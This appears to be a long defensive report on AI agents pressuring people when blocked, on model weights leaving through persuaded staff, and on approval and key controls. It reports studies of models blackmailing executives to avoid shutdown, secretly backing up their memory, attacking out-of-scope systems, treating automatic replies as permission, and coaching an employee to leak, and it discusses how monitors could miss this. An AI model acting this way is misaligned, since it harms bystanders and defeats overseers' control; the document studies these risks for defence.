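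An incident outside any test also suggests that agents put pressure on whoever is in their way. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. His decision was the obstacle from the start, and no technical defence had driven the agent to him.

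The agents at AISI already had internet access, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. OpenAI's agents did break out. This difference is what one would expect if agents take the easiest route available, but the models, tasks and instructions also differed, and three incidents are too few to separate these influences.

An AI agent may also switch targets more readily than a criminal gang does. As in the earlier example, a gang of exploit writers may first have to pay to learn deception. Mythos 5 was already skilled enough at both exploits and deception to try either, so moving from a server to a maintainer took little more than extra computing time. If blocked agents do turn to people, they could do so within hours, whereas criminals may take years. However, this argument is based on what switching requires, and there are no measurements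 from the incidents to test it.

### What an instruction can do

Scope is the set of systems and people that a task allows an agent to act on. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a clearer statement of scope would reduce attacks on outsiders. They used the ten simulated exercises that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to make such attacks. With the usual list of permitted networks, the model tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

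One sentence therefore prevented most of the attacks, though 8% is still far too high for an agent that runs thousands of times a day. The model sometimes attacked even after classifying the target as out of scope in its reasoning. Its stated justifications included that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left.

GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on those ten exercises. No human was there to answer, and the testing software always sent the same automatic message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. A company that uses a similar default reply to keep its agents working is, in effect, approving every request they make.

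Instructions also become less effective as an AI system keeps working. Anthropic replayed the PyPI run and its two other main incidents with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when it had taken three steps of its own since reading it.

This may help explain why the two sets of replays seem to conflict. In Anthropic's, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, signs that the target was real raised the share of cases in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in roughly 45% of cases with or without those signs. But when Anthropic added a line to the latest output identifying the service as live on the public internet, the model never continued by that route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of cases. AISI's clarifications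 had no such effect. They were scattered through a long set of notes, and the model was already deep into its attack.

### A better test of displacement

AISI's 100 exercises all began after earlier attempts had failed, so they can't show how often the same models would have approached a maintainer if the technical route had been open. Researchers could test this by building two versions of each exercise, identical except that one contains a flaw the model can find and use within the rules. It would be displacement if the models tried to deceive people much more often in the version without the flaw, while equal rates would mean they were willing to try deception whether or not a technical route was open.

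Such a test would cost much less than the trial of human credential holders described earlier. If a model attacked outsiders in 60% of blocked runs and 30% of open ones, about 40 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would need to keep the simulation convincing and check whether the model suspected it was being tested more often in one version than in the other. They should also record how long the model worked on the permitted target before attacking a person, because doing so only after ten hours is different behavior from doing so in the first minute.

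### Running agents in the meantime

Based on the findings about scope, anyone who gives an AI agent a hard task should name the systems and people it may approach, rule out everything else, and repeat these limits during long tasks. Network controls should enforce the same limits, since some agents ignored even direct orders. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, and it checks that the intended solution works.

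Monitoring should cover what an agent does as well as the reasons it gives. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. On an unfamiliar project, a sudden message to a stranger is a warning sign, whatever explanation comes with it.

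An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic's assessment describes another incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. A button that ends the task and reports it as unsolved would take very little work to add.

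## Judge whether a model's weights could leave through its own staff

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model outside its developer's control, and the developer can't get the copy back. That person might be a hacker, a dishonest employee, or an honest employee whom the model has talked into helping it leave. No case of a model persuading an employee this way appears in the paper by Dassanayake and colleagues, in a study of weight security by the research organisation RAND (2024), or in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). There is evidence for several of the necessary steps, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

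### The chain

For a model to leave this way, five things have to happen:

1. The model has a reason to leave.
2. It can talk to staff.
3. It finds someone with enough authority over the weights.
4. It moves that person to act.
5. The copying succeeds before anyone notices and stops it.

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each link's chance, given that the earlier links succeeded. If each of the five links had a one-in-ten chance, the chain would succeed once in 100,000 tries. A large AI company's staff may have that many conversations with its models in a few days, so even those odds are not very reassuring. A more capable model would also probably be better at several links at once. But a company that can reliably prevent the copying is safe even if it is wrong about the model's motives.

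### A reason to leave

The best-known evidence about motive comes from a study Anthropic published in June 2025, in which 16 models from several companies handled a fictional firm's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The 84% that Dassanayake and colleagues cite for Opus 4 comes from an earlier test.

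Critics objected that such scenarios left the models few options. Anthropic had said the same about the earlier test, in which Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it usually preferred to plead with decision-makers by email. The rates therefore show what a model does when it has few options, but not how often it would be in that position at work. The models were also trying to avoid being shut down, not to get a copy of themselves out of the company.

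Opus 4 blackmailed people in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. This is evidence against the idea that recognising the scenario as fiction led it to blackmail people.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The company first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, but this only cut misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Adding the reasons for behaving well cut it to 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data. This last result is the most encouraging because those conversations looked nothing like the test.

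But a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested. The company therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic accepts that its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

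Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation closer to an attempt to leave. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was running as an agent with instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When the shutdown came, it copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make copies, reasoning that it couldn't "risk being deleted". When it was told to remove the public backup, it took down the visible request to readers but created a secret file on GitHub. The memory files were only notes, not the model's weights. The researchers were also searching for failures, so the case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

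Goals other than survival, such as finishing a task, could also lead a model to try to get a copy of its weights out. The model behind the July 2026 attempt on an outside maintainer was trying to solve its exercise.

### Access and authority

The second link already holds at any company whose staff work with its models. Anthropic reported in February that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and producing data, and across its research, training and security work.

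Dassanayake and colleagues give this access as one reason a misaligned model would probably try to manipulate staff. Their other reasons are that almost any goal is easier to pursue without restrictions, and that models already manipulate people when doing so is rewarded. In one experiment they cite, models trained to earn good ratings from users learned to pick out vulnerable users and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else.

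This is a good argument that a misaligned model would consider going through staff, but it doesn't show that the model would prefer to. The models that took over AISI's simulated network could perhaps attack the servers that hold the weights instead. Better protection for those servers would make employees more attractive targets by comparison, which is the displacement argument applied to a model. No published experiment has varied the security around a model's weights to see whether the model targets staff.

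The third link is harder, since few employees can copy the weights and the model has to identify them. At Binance, attackers spent months learning who worked on the wallets. An internal model that can read the staff directory and the team's chat might find the equivalent information in minutes. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a model's knowledge of the company's structure, its administrators' privileges and the location of its weights. A company can also limit this knowledge by restricting what the model can read.

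The employee does not need direct access to the weights. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a model that becomes a valued assistant in safety research, then asks for wider access to find weaknesses sooner. Each request sounds reasonable, and eventually a researcher lets it examine its own weights. The model could then copy them itself, because people had removed the technical obstacles.

### Three ways to move a person

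Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception, each with two forms:

| Way | Form | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Inducement | Promising an ambitious employee a future reward |
| Incentives | Coercion | Threatening to reveal a secret |
| Persuasion | Rational | Arguing that wider access would speed up safety work |
| Persuasion | Non-rational | Appealing to friendship or guilt |
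| Deception | Explicit | Claiming that a manager has approved a transfer |
| Deception | Implicit | Not mentioning where a script will send its files |

Deception, bribery and sincere persuasion differ in what the employee knows. Bybit's signers were deceived about what they were approving, while Coinbase's agents knowingly took bribes. An employee whom the model has sincerely persuaded also knows what they are doing, but believes it is right and may feel no guilt that would give them away. Training staff to spot lies would help only against deception.

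Bribery may be the weakest of these methods for a model, because the employee has to believe that the model can deliver the reward. Persuasion is harder to assess, and a company can't estimate the odds from either of the two cases people often cite about it.

The first is a set of role-plays that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played an AI locked in a box, and the other player was a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours, and he couldn't offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers had been sure they would refuse, but both let the AI out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

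The players kept the transcripts secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work outside a game. The gatekeepers were also volunteers with an interest in the question, and they lost little by releasing the AI. The role-plays do suggest that people can be badly wrong about whether they could be persuaded, so an administrator's confidence that no model could persuade them is weak evidence that none could.

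In the second case, which is real, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine began testing in 2021 whether the company's language model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory text. He came to believe that it was sentient and told managers, who rejected the claim. He then found LaMDA a lawyer because, he said, it had asked for one, and in June 2022 he published edited conversations with the model. Google put him on leave and dismissed him the following month for breaking its confidentiality rules.

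Lemoine sided with LaMDA against Google and broke the company's rules, but there is no sign that he copied the model's weights or tried to, or that LaMDA was pursuing a plan. An employee can side with a model even if the model has no reason to leave, so the fourth link doesn't wholly depend on the first. LaMDA was far less capable than today's models, though other Google staff talked to it without reaching his conclusion.

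Lynch and colleagues more recently simulated a model trying to influence an employee. Claude Opus 4.5 was the assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. It found files suggesting that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted attack. It reported this to the leadership, who said they had seen the files and were confident in the result. After the release, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. A discussion channel shared with other companies didn't let AI assistants post.

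The model then considered which colleagues might help and settled on Jenny, a junior researcher. It sent her the evidence, told her the files might soon disappear, and explained that a human could post in the channel. When she said she was afraid of losing her job, it replied that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower, but it also promised her every document if she decided to act. Finally, it helped her word a post to look like an ordinary technical question, and she posted it.

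Nobody had suggested going outside the company. The model turned to Jenny after its own channels closed, which is the order displacement predicts. Its method was close to sincere persuasion, since its concern was justified in the story. However, an AI system played Jenny, so the simulation shows what a model may attempt but not whether a person would go along with it. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching, but they did count direct leaks by the models, which occurred in at most 3 of 20 runs for any model.

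### Why staff differ from strangers

A fraudster who phones an employee has to explain who they are and why they are calling. At Drift, attackers spent months and more than $1 million to seem trustworthy. A company's own model already has a legitimate reason to talk to an engineer, and may have given that engineer good advice every day for a year. Checking every answer would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, so the engineer learns to check less. The longest trial of friendly contact before a harmful-looking request lasted only a week, with 22 volunteers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a year of useful work.

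Staff may also care about the model. Some people who build AI systems think the systems may have interests that matter morally, and Anthropic has a research programme on the question. Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a model might convince an employee that it deserves moral consideration and that this requires freeing it from its restrictions. They take no position on whether such a claim would be true. An employee could accept that the model deserves moral consideration without agreeing that it must be freed, just as someone can object to how a laboratory keeps its animals without releasing them.

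Treating such concern as disloyalty would probably make things worse, because employees would have to choose between staying silent and acting alone. A company can instead let them complain to someone with real authority. It can also remove some of the grounds for concern, as Anthropic did in November 2025 when it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That promise gives an employee who fears a model will be destroyed less reason to save a copy, and it may give the model less reason to ask for one to be saved.

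Some differences favour the company. Its staff know more than most people about how models mislead, and they can ask a fresh copy that doesn't remember the earlier conversation the same question. If the system keeps no memory between sessions, it can't easily build a relationship with them. Staff who helped the weights leave would also risk losing a well-paid job and perhaps being prosecuted. No experiment has measured which of these effects is larger.

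### Getting the weights out

An employee persuaded to steal a model's weights still has to move a very large file. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. If a company capped transfers out of its secure network at one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days.

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, each based on the attackers it should usually stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND first considers insiders at level 3, alongside criminal syndicates. A company at level 2 may have guarded data centres, hardware keys and encrypted weights, but RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks such a company still faces.

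At level 3, few people can reach the weights. They must go through software that lets them use the model without copying it, and sensitive operations need more than one person's consent. The company also has two independent layers of security and hires outside experts to test its defenses, including against insiders. These measures don't depend on why an employee acts, so they work the same way whether a foreign spy or the model persuaded them. That makes the measures more dependable than guesses about a model's motives.

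Anthropic had several such controls by February 2026. It restricted transfer rates, required a second employee to approve access to the weights and allowed only approved software on staff computers. But its protections were not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These are the people a model would most need to persuade. Anthropic said that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

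The same report lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, as one of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gives five reasons for thinking the risk is low. It expects monitoring to catch a failed attempt, sees no hidden goal that would drive one, and thinks an escaped model could do limited harm and would struggle to support itself. The fifth reason, which it considers weak, is the extra security around the weights. All five concern a model acting for itself, and none covers an employee who helps it.

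Monitoring a model's actions may not catch it persuading an engineer to run a command, because the model may do nothing suspicious itself. For more than 90% of Anthropic's staff, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude made. It flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week, which other models filtered and summarised, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor caught 91% of one set of 187 artificial attacks. Anthropic was also relying partly on its staff being hard to persuade, because it expected that Opus 4.6 couldn't convincingly explain away blatant misbehaviour to the people investigating it. It hadn't measured how well such investigations work.

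Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered more capable models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, says the report's central assumption is that the models cannot scheme without leaving evidence. If that is right, a lack of evidence is reassuring, though less so about persuasion, because a good argument for wider access looks like ordinary help even to someone reading the transcript. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, says the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. The company's later checks on recorded activity still missed some employees and some work on sensitive computers.

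Other developers have treated manipulation in their rules mainly as something people do with a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September, but defined it by the damage people could do by misusing a model on a large scale. Neither change specifically addressed a model persuading the developer's own employees.

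### Outsiders who target the same staff

A spy or criminal who uses AI to deceive an AI company's staff presents a different problem. The attacker already has a motive, so the first link is certain. The second link is harder to establish because the attacker starts as a stranger to the staff. The company can't retrain the attacker's model or read its conversations, at least if the model runs on someone else's computers.

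RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. It points out that attackers needn't reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as campaigners for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or invent a plan to slow AI down for one who thinks it is advancing too fast. By the same reasoning, an attacker could pose as a defender of the model's welfare. Extortion can begin with a small favour, such as copying a harmless file, which the attacker later threatens to expose.

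AI makes this preparation easier, because a model can research hundreds of employees and maintain a false identity for each approach. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state groups and criminals already misusing its models. The company thinks AI adds more danger by helping throughout an attack than by finding software flaws alone. For example, North Korea has used Claude to get its workers hired, which falls under one of RAND's human routes.

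One person with legitimate access can be enough for a model's weights to leak. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and someone soon posted the weights publicly. In early 2024 Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had given the weights to people outside its own staff, and nobody has suggested that a model persuaded those people to leak them.

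Contractors create a similar weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a digital key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. The workers took no weights. Anthropic could cancel the key within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it couldn't have done with a copy of the model.

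### What a company can test

Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested whether a leading model could achieve a misaligned goal by manipulating people in a realistic workplace. They propose giving an employee a normal task and an AI assistant with a second goal that the employee doesn't know about. The assistant can reach that goal only by getting the employee to take one suspicious step, such as revealing a password or running a command.

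As an example of a passing mark, they suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Showing this would take about 4,600 attempts with no successes, and few companies have enough suitable employees for that many. A rate of 0.1% might still be too high, because the model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

A company probably can't prove by experiment that its staff are impossible to persuade. It can much more easily test whether an employee who had been persuaded could get the weights out. It could ask one employee with access to the weights to try to take out a dummy file of the same size, using only their own authority and whatever help the model gives. The company would then learn whether the file got out, how long that took and who noticed.

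## Arrange keys and approvals so that one deceived person is not enough

If the dummy file gets out, an attacker could steal the real one by persuading one employee. One person may also be enough to release a payment, publish a software update or switch off monitoring. The remedy is to arrange authority so that an attack succeeds only after several separate mistakes. The order of the steps below matters because a gap in an early one can undo a later one. For example, a second approver adds little protection to a payment if one help-desk worker can reset both approvers' logins.

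### List everyone whose consent is enough

For each action that it couldn't reverse, or that could do more harm than it could bear, an organisation should list every person, or smallest group, whose consent would be enough to let it happen. This list is the human part of Schneier's attack tree. It should include people who never approve the action but can give someone else the power to approve it, such as help-desk staff, outside contractors, and anyone who can register a new signing device or change the approval rules. At Drift, it would have included whoever could set the compulsory wait to zero. Software with broad permissions, such as Binance's internal AI tool had, belongs on the list too.

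The list shows where the other steps are needed, but it doesn't stop any attack by itself. It takes a few days to write and goes out of date as people change jobs. It fails if it leaves someone out, so someone outside the team should look for a way to get the action done without involving anyone on the list. The organisation should also restrict who can read the list, because it contains the kind of information that Binance's attackers spent months working out.

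### Remove authority nobody needs

Suppose an attacker approaches every administrator and has a 1% chance of deceiving each, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving at least one is 33% with forty administrators and under 8% with eight. Removing unused authority reduces this risk and is often the cheapest improvement. It also works against bribery.

The remaining authority can be narrower. An engineer may need to install programs on test servers but not on the server that signs withdrawals, or may need that access for two hours rather than permanently. With narrower access, people sometimes have to wait for permission. If they wait too often, they start sharing logins, or managers grant temporary rights that nobody takes away. Giving too few people authority is also risky, because if only one person can act, the organisation may be helpless when that person is ill.

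### Bind credentials to devices

The people still on the list should log in with passkeys or hardware keys, which don't work on a fake site. The organisation also has to switch off passwords and text-message codes for those accounts, or an attacker will ask for those instead.

Even then, the login doesn't protect against an attacker who controls a computer where the employee is already logged in, as happened at Safe{Wallet}. Employees should therefore use a separate computer for high-stakes actions and nothing else. A Binance engineer opened a fake coding assignment on a work computer, and a separate machine for sensitive work would have made that mistake less useful to the attackers. Each person would need a second computer, and switching between the two would be a nuisance.

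### Make recovery as strict as login

A lost key has to be replaceable, and attackers can exploit the replacement process. According to a joint advisory by the FBI (2023) and partner agencies, updated in July 2025, callers posing as employees have persuaded help desk staff to move the extra login check to the callers' own devices.

The bleach maker Clorox is suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million over an attack in 2023. Clorox alleges that the attackers simply called and asked for credentials, as Assured (2025) reports. Cognizant denies responsibility. After attacks on British retailers in spring 2025, the NCSC urged organisations to review how their help desks reset passwords, according to the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*.

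*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, treats adding a device and recovering an account as separate events. To add a device, the user must normally log in at the account's level of security, or at the new device's level if that is lower. The service must also notify the user through a separate channel. NIST advises services to encourage users to have at least two separate ways to log in. Someone who loses one hardware key can then use a spare, which costs a few tens of dollars, to register another without asking the help desk.

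Recovery is for people who can no longer log in at the required level. At the middle of its three levels, NIST accepts any of these:

- two recovery codes obtained in different ways, for example one that the user printed out earlier and one sent by text message
- one recovery code plus a login method that still works
- a repeat of the original identity check

The same rules apply at the highest level, except that users who originally proved their identity in person under the strictest procedure must also match a fingerprint, face or other biometric record from that meeting. For everyone else, recovery can be easier to exploit than login. A caller can persuade someone to read out two codes, even if that person's hardware key would not have worked on the caller's website. NIST also lets services recover accounts through a human agent if they analyse the risk and document the method.

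An organisation can set stricter rules for replacing the keys of the few people on its list. It could require them to collect a new key in person or have two colleagues who know them confirm the request. Either way, it could stop the new key from approving anything serious for three days. It should send notices to every address it had on file before the request, because an attacker may have just added a new one. A signer who loses both keys may then be unable to work for several days, so the organisation needs enough other signers to cover.

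Help-desk staff need a rule for callers who fail the check as well as for those who pass, and NCSC New Zealand's *Attack on the helpdesk* recommends deciding both in advance. It describes callers who claim to be in a hurry, warn that the boss will be angry, or have a baby crying in the background. Staff can resist this pressure more easily if they have no power to make an exception, because they can then refuse without telling a distressed colleague that they doubt the story.

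### Show signers what they are approving

Bybit's signers approved a transaction that a tampered web page had disguised. A trusted display is a separate screen, usually on the signing device, that takes its information from the transaction itself. An attacker who controls the web page or the signer's computer still can't change what that screen shows.

The screen helps only if the signer can understand it. In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, launched a standard intended to end blind signing, the approval of transactions that the signer can't read. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, links blind signing to billions of dollars in losses, including Bybit's. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains how it works:

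1. Anyone can submit a description that translates a type of transaction into plain language.
2. Independent reviewers vouch for the description's accuracy.
3. Each wallet's developer decides which reviewers to trust.
4. The wallet shows the signer the description instead of a string of characters.

Ledger, the device maker that first proposed the format, has its devices verify the description themselves, so a compromised computer can't substitute a false one.

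Under the standard, signers rely partly on the people who write and review transaction descriptions. OneKey's *Ethereum Foundation’s Clear Signing Standard Aims to End Blind Signing Risk* warns that a wrong description can mislead signers. An attacker could try to deceive a reviewer into approving one. Some transactions will have no description, and an organisation should refuse to sign those if they could give away control of its money.

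People can also ignore a clear and accurate screen. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), many users click through signing requests as if they were routine confirmations. Signers may read the screen more carefully if they have to enter details from it, such as the amount and the last digits of the destination account, instead of pressing "approve". This takes longer, so it suits ten large transfers a week better than a thousand small ones.

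The same method works outside cryptocurrency. Someone approving a bank payment can read the account number on a device that gets it from the bank, and someone approving a software release can see the actual changes instead of the author's summary. However, the signer can't learn from any display whether the payment is a good idea. If a fraudster has convinced the signer that a fake supplier is real, the screen will accurately show a payment to that supplier.

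### Require several approvers

Suppose an attacker has a chance p of deceiving each of two approvers. If one approver's mistake has no connection with the other's, the chance of deceiving both is p². Usually there is some connection. The correlation r measures it on a scale from 0, where the mistakes are unrelated, to 1, where the approvers always make the same mistake. The chance of deceiving both is:

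p² + r·p(1 − p)

Once the first approver has fallen for the story, the chance that the second does too is p + r(1 − p). If p is 10% and r is 0.5, that chance is 55%, so the chance that both are deceived is 10% × 55%, or 5.5%.

With an invented cost of $6,000 for each attempt on the pair, and p at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that the second falls for it once the first has | Chance of deceiving both | Cost per success |
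|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | $600,000 |
| 0.08 | 17% | 1.7% | About $349,000 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | About $109,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | $60,000 |

Deceiving a single approver would also cost the attacker $60,000 per success if an attempt cost the same as it does with two. At a correlation of 1, the second approver therefore adds work for the company without adding any for the attacker.

The correlation of about 0.08 is calculated from the spread in click rates across ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation, sent to its staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Among employees who received no training after a mistake, the share who clicked ranged from 1.6% for an email about resetting a password to 31% for one about holiday policy. A more convincing email fools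 more of the people who receive it, so their mistakes tend to coincide even if they never speak to each other. The correlation would probably be higher among approvers who also share a screen or a boss.

A real attacker would choose the best story instead of picking one at random. Two people deciding independently would both click about 2% of the time at the average click rate of 14%, but nearly 10% of the time at the holiday email's rate of 31%.

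The number of people who *may* approve also matters. If the attacker can approach everyone in the group, p is 10% and the mistakes are unrelated, the chances are:

| Rule | Chance that enough people approve |
|---|---|
| Both of two people | 1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% |
| Any two of five | 8.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% |

Drift let any two of five council members approve a change. On these numbers, that is only slightly better than relying on one person. Approaching all five takes the attacker more work and gives more people a chance to raise the alarm, but having more approvers than the rule requires still weakens it considerably.

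A company can keep the spares without this weakness by having the system pick two of the five at random for each request. The attacker must then have deceived both of those people, and the chance of that falls back to 1%. This is less convenient if one of them is on a plane. The system should also keep the same pair when a request is resubmitted, because otherwise the attacker could cancel and resubmit it until the system picked two people who had been deceived.

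### Keep approvers from failing together

Two approvers who read the same explanation from the same requester can easily fall for the same lie. The second approver should check the request against something the requester didn't write, such as the original contract or the supplier's existing account details. This takes longer than reading a summary, and it fails if an attacker has altered the records too.

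A shared display has the same effect, as happened at Bybit. Approvers can use devices from different makers and software from different suppliers, so that tampering with one product deceives only one person. The company then has more products to maintain. Approvers who ask the same AI assistant whether a request looks safe can also all be misled by the same wrong answer, especially if they are deciding on that assistant's own access.

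The third common cause is deference. An accountant who sees that the finance director has already signed may assume the director checked the request, when the director signed expecting the accountant to check it. The system can hide each decision until everyone has made one. It can also avoid pairing people with their own managers, though that may be impossible in a small company.

### Add a delay and a call back

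A delay between approval and execution gives someone else a chance to notice a mistake, but it has no effect if nobody is watching the queue. If a watcher would catch half of all fraudulent requests during a one-day wait, then at a correlation of 0.5 the attacker's chance of success falls from 5.5% to about 2.8%, and the cost per success doubles to about $218,000. The watcher needs an alert that makes sense without background knowledge, and the authority to cancel a request without anyone else's approval.

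The wait should begin when the whole group can see the request. At Drift, the attackers could keep valid signatures until they were ready, so a wait that began with the first signature might have run out before anyone knew about the request. Because attackers can keep signatures this way, approvals should expire. Slower decisions also remove AI's advantage over a skilled human persuader.

In a callback, the approver ends the conversation and calls the requester on a number the company already had. This takes a few minutes and works equally well against a hired impostor and a synthetic voice, because nobody has to judge how the caller sounds. It fails if the attacker has changed the number in the company's records, so changing a signer's number needs the same checks as replacing a key.

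The approver must also call the right person. An accountant who requests a payment because someone impersonated the chief executive will sincerely confirm the request, so the approver needs to call the real chief executive. A call back wouldn't have prevented the Bybit theft, because staff really had planned a transfer that day and would have confirmed it. A large transfer therefore needs both a call back to confirm who is asking and a trusted display to confirm what they are asking for.

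### Don't rely on training or lie detection

Many organisations respond to phishing by training their staff to recognise it. The trial at UC San Diego Health is among the best tests of this approach. The hospital sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023, and randomly assigned the employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked on a link saw a lesson if they were in a training group and an error page if they were in the control group.

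Ho and colleagues found that trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no significant difference. One reason may be that few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway.

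With the invented numbers above, cutting p from 10% to 8.3% would lower the chance of deceiving both approvers from 5.5% to 4.5%. Cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.08 would instead lower that chance to 1.7%. A company with limited time should therefore separate its approvers' sources of information before it buys another training course.

Later studies partly support this. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and found no significant benefit from either lectures or interactive exercises. Only 462 people received no training, so the study could have missed a small effect. Harder emails raised the click rate from 7% to 15%.

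Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, are more optimistic. They followed about 1,300 employees at 20 European companies, where anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. Unsafe responses fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year. Making the course compulsory may have stopped people from closing the page. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so easier emails could account for some of the fall.

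When people are taught, and which people, may matter too. University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) describes experiments with thousands of students in which explaining a phishing test to everyone afterwards worked better than immediately teaching only those who clicked. The training company KnowBe4 supplied software and some of the funding.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 phishing tests of 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson itself raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained how to report an email, or that appealed to emotion,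 largely removed this effect. The researchers suspect that a mistake without consequences can teach people that clicking is harmless.

Quiz results are a weaker guide to what people do at work. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 people a three-minute lesson on AI-assisted manipulation. They scored 65% on a test straight afterwards, against 57% for a comparison group, but the trial didn't measure their behaviour on the job weeks later.

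None of these studies tested people who approve grave actions. Training such people to follow a call-back rule is also a different task from training them to spot a lie, and may well be easier. Still, the studies are evidence against any plan that depends on staff recognising deception.

People are also poor at spotting lies in conversation. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a 2023 experiment at University College London, listeners recognised synthetic speech 73% of the time, and showing them examples first helped only slightly.

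Software that checks calls for synthetic voices can raise far more false alarms than true ones, because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real callers. If ten calls in 10,000 are fake, it flags nine of them along with about 200 genuine employees. Staff who see 22 false alarms for every true one will soon learn to ignore them. An alarm can justify an extra check, but staff should always make the call back, even when the software flags nothing.

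### Protect the people who oversee AI

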